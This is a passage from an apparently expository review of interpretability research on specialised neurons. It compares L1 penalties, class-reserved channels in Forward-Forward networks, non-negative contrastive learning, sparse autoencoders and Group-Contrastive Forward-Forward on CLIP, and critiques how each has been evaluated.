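A neuron that detects water could pass the first two tests if both datasets show nearly all their drakes on ponds and few other classes near water. The third and fourth tests separate the bird from its surroundings. If the neuron fires for drakes on grass but stops when an editor changes only the colour of the head, "green head" would be a better label.

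The last two tests concern how the network uses the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos suggest making predictions about this quantitative. If a network relies on individual neurons that detect curves, deleting one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity for curves. If it relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing activity along a curve-selective combination should lower that accuracy more than deleting single neurons does.

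For a Forward-Forward neuron, the tests would also have to vary the label written into the image. If a neuron thought to detect sevens also fires for an image of a five labelled 7, "horizontal bar with the label 7" may be a better name for it than "seven".

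## Can training for specialisation make features easier to interpret?

The specialised neurons discussed so far were a by-product of training for something else. Researchers have also tried to produce them deliberately, by penalising activity, reserving neurons for particular classes or forbidding negative outputs. These methods change which inputs a neuron responds to, but few of the researchers have directly tested whether they also make the neuron easier to understand.

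### Penalising activity

An L1 penalty adds a small multiple of the hidden layers' total activity to the loss, so training silences neurons that do too little to reduce the error. Tosato and colleagues added this penalty to their cross-entropy networks, with a multiplier of 0.0000025. The table gives the Hoyer scores of the three hidden layers.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.32, 0.19, 0.23 | 0.35, 0.24, 0.25 |
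| Cross-entropy with L1 penalty | 0.97, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.79, 0.78 |
| Forward-Forward | 0.92, 0.81, 0.62 | 0.85, 0.61, 0.63 |

The penalty made the networks at least as sparse as the Forward-Forward ones in nearly every layer, but the ensembles for different digits still overlapped. One likely reason is that the penalty does not depend on which class causes the activity. A neuron that fires on a tenth of the images in every class is penalised as much as one that fires on every image of a single class.

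Tosato and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the penalised networks. Without the penalty, the cross-entropy network reached 98.2% on MNIST, compared with 94.0% for Forward-Forward. A network can be made sparse without losing much accuracy, as Cetin and colleagues showed with a lightly penalised language model.

### Reserving channels for classes

A more direct approach is to decide in advance which neurons belong to which class. Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Channel-wise Competitive Learning for the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, divide the channels of each convolutional layer into equal blocks, one per class. The goodness G of a block is its mean squared activation, and each layer minimises its own loss:

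loss = −log(exp(G_correct) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ))

With ten classes, if the correct block has a goodness of 3 and the other nine each have a goodness of 1, the layer gives the correct class a probability of 45%. Training raises this probability by making the correct block more active relative to the rest. The method needs no negative images and no label in the picture, so a channel cannot become selective by detecting the label.

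The network alternates between ordinary convolutional layers, where every channel receives input from all channels in the previous layer, and grouped layers. In a grouped layer, the block for a class receives input only from the same class's block in the previous layer.

The best version misclassified 0.58% of MNIST digits and 21.9% of CIFAR10 images, compared with 0.56% and 13.6% for a backpropagation network with the same architecture. This version used a separate classifier trained on the last layer's output. When the researchers chose the class with the most active block instead, the CIFAR10 error rose to 27.3%, so this method misses some of the class information. That information could be in the other blocks, or in where in the image the channels respond, which averaging discards.

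Papachristodoulou and colleagues show activity maps for a seven and a four as evidence of what the blocks do. In the last two of the four layers, the block for the correct digit is more active than the others. Training rewards this pattern, so the maps confirm that training worked but reveal little about what the channels detect. For example, a channel reserved for drakes could still detect water.

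Fixed blocks also give every class the same number of channels, however hard the class is to recognise, and leave no channels for features that classes share. The first layer of the ten-class network has only 20 channels, or two per class. For CIFAR-100, the researchers trained the first two of three stages on 20 broader categories instead of the 100 classes.

In *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment* (Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2026), the network instead learns how to assign channels to classes. Each channel has a weight for every class, and its weights add up to 1, so a channel might count 0.6 towards cats and 0.4 towards dogs. One penalty pushes each channel towards a few classes, and another pushes different classes towards different channels.

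On CIFAR-100, this network reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for fixed blocks and 70.7% for backpropagation. The penalties on sharing contributed little to this improvement over fixed blocks. In a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 79.5% with fixed blocks to 84.0% without either penalty and 84.2% with both. In deeper networks, the penalties added at most 0.9 points. The rest of the gain came from learning the assignments and from changes in how the network pools and normalises activity.

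Ghader and colleagues measured only accuracy. The learned weights show which classes a channel's activity supports, but the weights of an ordinary output layer give similar information. Neither set of weights identifies the feature that activates the channel.

### Forbidding negative features

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to give copies of the same image similar feature vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The training objective measures similarity by the dot product, which stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so it does not favour lining up a meaningful feature with a single entry of the vector.

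*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a ReLU to the network's output. The solution can then no longer be rotated freely, because most rotations would make some entries negative. As with class means in a ReLU layer, two of these non-negative output vectors have a dot product of zero only if no entry is positive in both.

Their theory assumes that images belong to hidden groups and that two copies of an image are like two independent draws from the same group. One optimal solution then has a feature for each group, with the value

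P(group | image) / √P(group)

With two equally common groups, an image that clearly belongs to the first has the features (1.41, 0), and an image that could equally belong to either has (0.71, 0.71). If every group has at least one image that belongs to it alone, this is the only optimal solution, apart from reordering or rescaling the features. But the groups don't have to match any class or human concept. A group could be one type of car, and the theory even allows every original image to be its own group.

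About 90% of the features were zero for each image, whereas ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. Some of this sparsity may be unused capacity, because in one example 86 of 512 features never fired. Wang and colleagues also measured how much information each feature carries that the others lack. This score rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100 features but barely changed over all features, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the improvement was confined to a minority.

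Constraining features to be non-negative did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 68.9% with the non-negative features and 66.8% with ordinary ones. Keeping only the 512 most active of the 2,048 non-negative features left accuracy at 68.9%, while keeping a random 512 lowered it to 64.3%. In a standard classifier trained with labels, making both the features and the class weights non-negative raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%.

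Class consistency measures how well a feature matches a class. It is the share of the images activating the feature that come from the most common class among them. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports these averages.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Non-negative | 53.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
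| Non-negative with gates | 56.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% |

The scores in the top row are at chance level because an ordinary feature is nonzero on almost every image. Non-negative features score much higher than chance, but on ImageNet-100 about 85% of the images that activate a typical feature come from outside its main class.

Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to features that classes share, such as blue sky. Comparing two copies of a bird photograph strengthens a sky feature, while comparing the bird with a plane weakens it. They therefore add a small gating network that switches off selected features for each image, and penalise it for leaving too many on. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.4%. The model also kept its information about backgrounds, since a linear classifier could still identify the background in bird photographs with about 93% accuracy, as well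 as before. Consistency was lower with the larger ResNet-50, at 13.4% with gates and 6.4% without.

Class consistency measures class selectivity, although Cui and colleagues call it an interpretability metric. Suppose a feature fires only for blue sky, and blue sky is equally common in ten classes. The feature has one clear meaning, but its consistency is only 10%. Switching it off would raise average consistency but remove a feature that is easy to understand.

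### Searching outside the neurons

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged and looks for meaningful directions in its activity, which need not line up with neurons. Its single hidden layer turns an activation vector x into a list of features f, and its output layer uses them to reconstruct x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

A common training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in the original layer.

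Suppose feature A produces the activations (3, 1) in two neurons and feature B produces (1, 3). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither has a single meaning. An autoencoder that has learned these two directions can describe (3, 1) as A alone and (4, 4) as A and B together. It needs no labels, and researchers can apply it to a model that somebody else trained.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe several limits of this approach in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. The data do not determine a unique set of features, so training can produce different sets. Each feature has to be a single direction, although there is evidence that some concepts need several dimensions or lie on curved surfaces. The method also lists features such as "golden retriever", "various dogs" and "animal scenes" without showing how they are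 related.

Tang and colleagues propose a rival method, so their assessment is not neutral. They also cite these limits from earlier work rather than testing them. Sparse features need checking like any others, as Zhang and colleagues' examination of supposed first-letter detectors showed.

### Separate neuron groups for each category

The rival method, Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward, combines reserved neurons with contrastive pairs. Tang and colleagues use it to study CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. They keep CLIP fixed and train a three-layer network on its image vectors.

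1. They assign every training image to a coarse category. STL-10 already has ten classes, and they combine the 1,000 ImageNet classes into about 300 categories.
2. Each category gets its own group of neurons in every layer. The groups share no weights, so the ImageNet version consists of about 300 separate small networks.
3. Adding the CLIP vectors of two images from the same category makes a positive pair. Adding vectors from two different categories makes a negative pair.
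4. Each layer learns on its own to raise the group's goodness, its mean squared activation, on positive pairs and lower it on negative pairs.

The loss for each layer is

loss = −log σ(G_pos − θ_pos) − log σ(θ_neg − G_neg)

where σ is the sigmoid function and the two θs are fixed thresholds.

Tang and colleagues argue that each group is trained only on its own category and so must learn distinctions within it, such as those between dog breeds. But every negative pair includes an image from another category. The group for dogs learns to respond more to two dogs than to a dog and a truck, and so learns to tell dogs from trucks.

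A calculation suggests that the loss favours features that respond to a whole category. Suppose one neuron activates at 1 for each dog in a pair, another activates at 1 for each spaniel, and half of the dogs are spaniels.

| Neuron | Mean squared activation, two dogs | Mean squared activation, dog and truck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to all dogs | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Responds to spaniels | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

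The dog neuron separates the two kinds of pair three times as well. Neurons may still come to respond most strongly to particular breeds because they start with different weights, but the objective does not require it.

The paper also presents the method as an alternative to sparsity. The method has no sparsity penalty, but its design makes activity sparse. During training, each input activates only one group, which is at most 10% of the neurons for STL-10 and about 0.3% for ImageNet.

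### What the score of 0.83 measures

Tang and colleagues evaluated the neurons by finding the 20 images that most strongly activated each one. They kept the neurons whose top images had the most similar CLIP vectors. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model that can process images, described each image and wrote one sentence about what a neuron's 20 images had in common. GPT-5.4-mini and a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, then read the descriptions and judged whether the sentence applied to each image.

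The results cover 430 neurons and 8,600 images. The sentence applied to 82.9% of the images according to GPT-5.4-mini and 82.4% according to Gemini-3-Flash. The two models gave the same answer for 91.0% of the images. At these rates, they would agree on about 71% of images by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69.

The average score is hard to interpret because the neurons were chosen for having similar top images, which are easier to summarise in a sentence and so raise the score. The result shows that the method can produce such neurons, but not how common they are. The paper also does not explain how the sample reached 430 neurons, since keeping 20 per layer, as it describes, would give only 120 for two three-layer networks.

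The test also used the same 20 images to write and check the explanation. It included no images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. A broad description such as "an outdoor scene" could therefore score well even if most outdoor scenes did not activate the neuron. Both judges read the same descriptions, so their agreement does not rule this out or show that the descriptions were accurate.

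Tang and colleagues also report no control scores for random directions, an untrained version of their network, CLIP's own neurons or a sparse autoencoder, and their appendix contains only more example images. CLIP places similar images close together, so random directions in its vectors might also score highly after the same screening, just as random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons.

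The paper's central claim is that features become more abstract with depth. In the selected examples, a first-layer neuron responds to eggnog, a second-layer neuron to chains, knots, padlocks and other things that fasten or link, and a third-layer neuron to water in the background. The paper has no measure of abstraction. A direct test would be to have people rate how abstract each neuron's images are without knowing which layer it came from.

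Even if a neuron in the added network has a clear meaning, it might not explain how CLIP works. The added network has three nonlinear layers and learns from category labels, so it could construct a concept that CLIP never uses. Researchers could check this by altering the part of CLIP's vector that drives the neuron and seeing whether CLIP's matches between images and captions change as expected.

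Tang and colleagues also trained image classifiers from scratch with their method.

| Dataset | Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 75.8% | 87.9% |
| STL-10 | 68.4% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They describe these results as the best among Forward-Forward algorithms, but Papachristodoulou and colleagues had already reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.2% on CIFAR-100 in 2023. The interpretability scores come from the networks attached to CLIP, not from these classifiers, so there is no evidence yet of a trade-off between accuracy and clearer neurons in the classifiers.

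### Labels, retraining and evidence

The methods differ most in what they require and in how researchers have tested them.

| Method | Labels needed | What researchers train | Accuracy | Evidence about the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (Tosato and colleagues) | classes, for the task itself | the whole network | not reported | sparsity and overlap between ensembles |
| Fixed channel blocks (Papachristodoulou and colleagues) | classes | the whole network | 78.1% on CIFAR10, against 86.4% with backpropagation | activity maps for two digits |
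| Learned channel assignment (Ghader and colleagues) | classes | the whole network | 63.5% on CIFAR-100, against 70.7% with backpropagation | none |
| Non-negative contrastive learning (Wang and colleagues) | none | the whole network | 68.9% on ImageNet-100, against 66.8% without the constraint | class consistency, separation of features, example images |
| Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward on CLIP (Tang and colleagues) | coarse categories | an added network | CLIP unchanged | judgements by two language models |
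| Sparse autoencoders | none | an added network | original model unchanged | F1 scores for labelled concepts, in the study by Zhang and colleagues |

None of the evidence in the table comes from people judging what a neuron means. The first four methods require retraining, which is a serious obstacle for an existing model, particularly a large one. An added network avoids retraining, but researchers then have to show that its features play a part in the original model.

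If a designer uses labels to reserve a channel for sevens, the channel's selectivity for sevens is no longer evidence that the network found a meaningful feature. It would be more useful to know whether the channel has a clear meaning within the class, such as a horizontal bar, but none of the studies of reserved channels measures this. Non-negative contrastive learning avoids this problem because it doesn't assign features to classes in advance, but somebody then has to work out what each feature means.

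For a fair comparison, researchers would train the same architecture with and without each constraint and choose neurons at random instead of screening them. People or models would write an explanation of each neuron from one set of images and test it on another set that included images on which the neuron was silent. They would do the same for random directions. If neurons from the constrained network scored higher than both neurons from the unconstrained network and random directions, the constraint would have made them easier to interpret as well as more selective.
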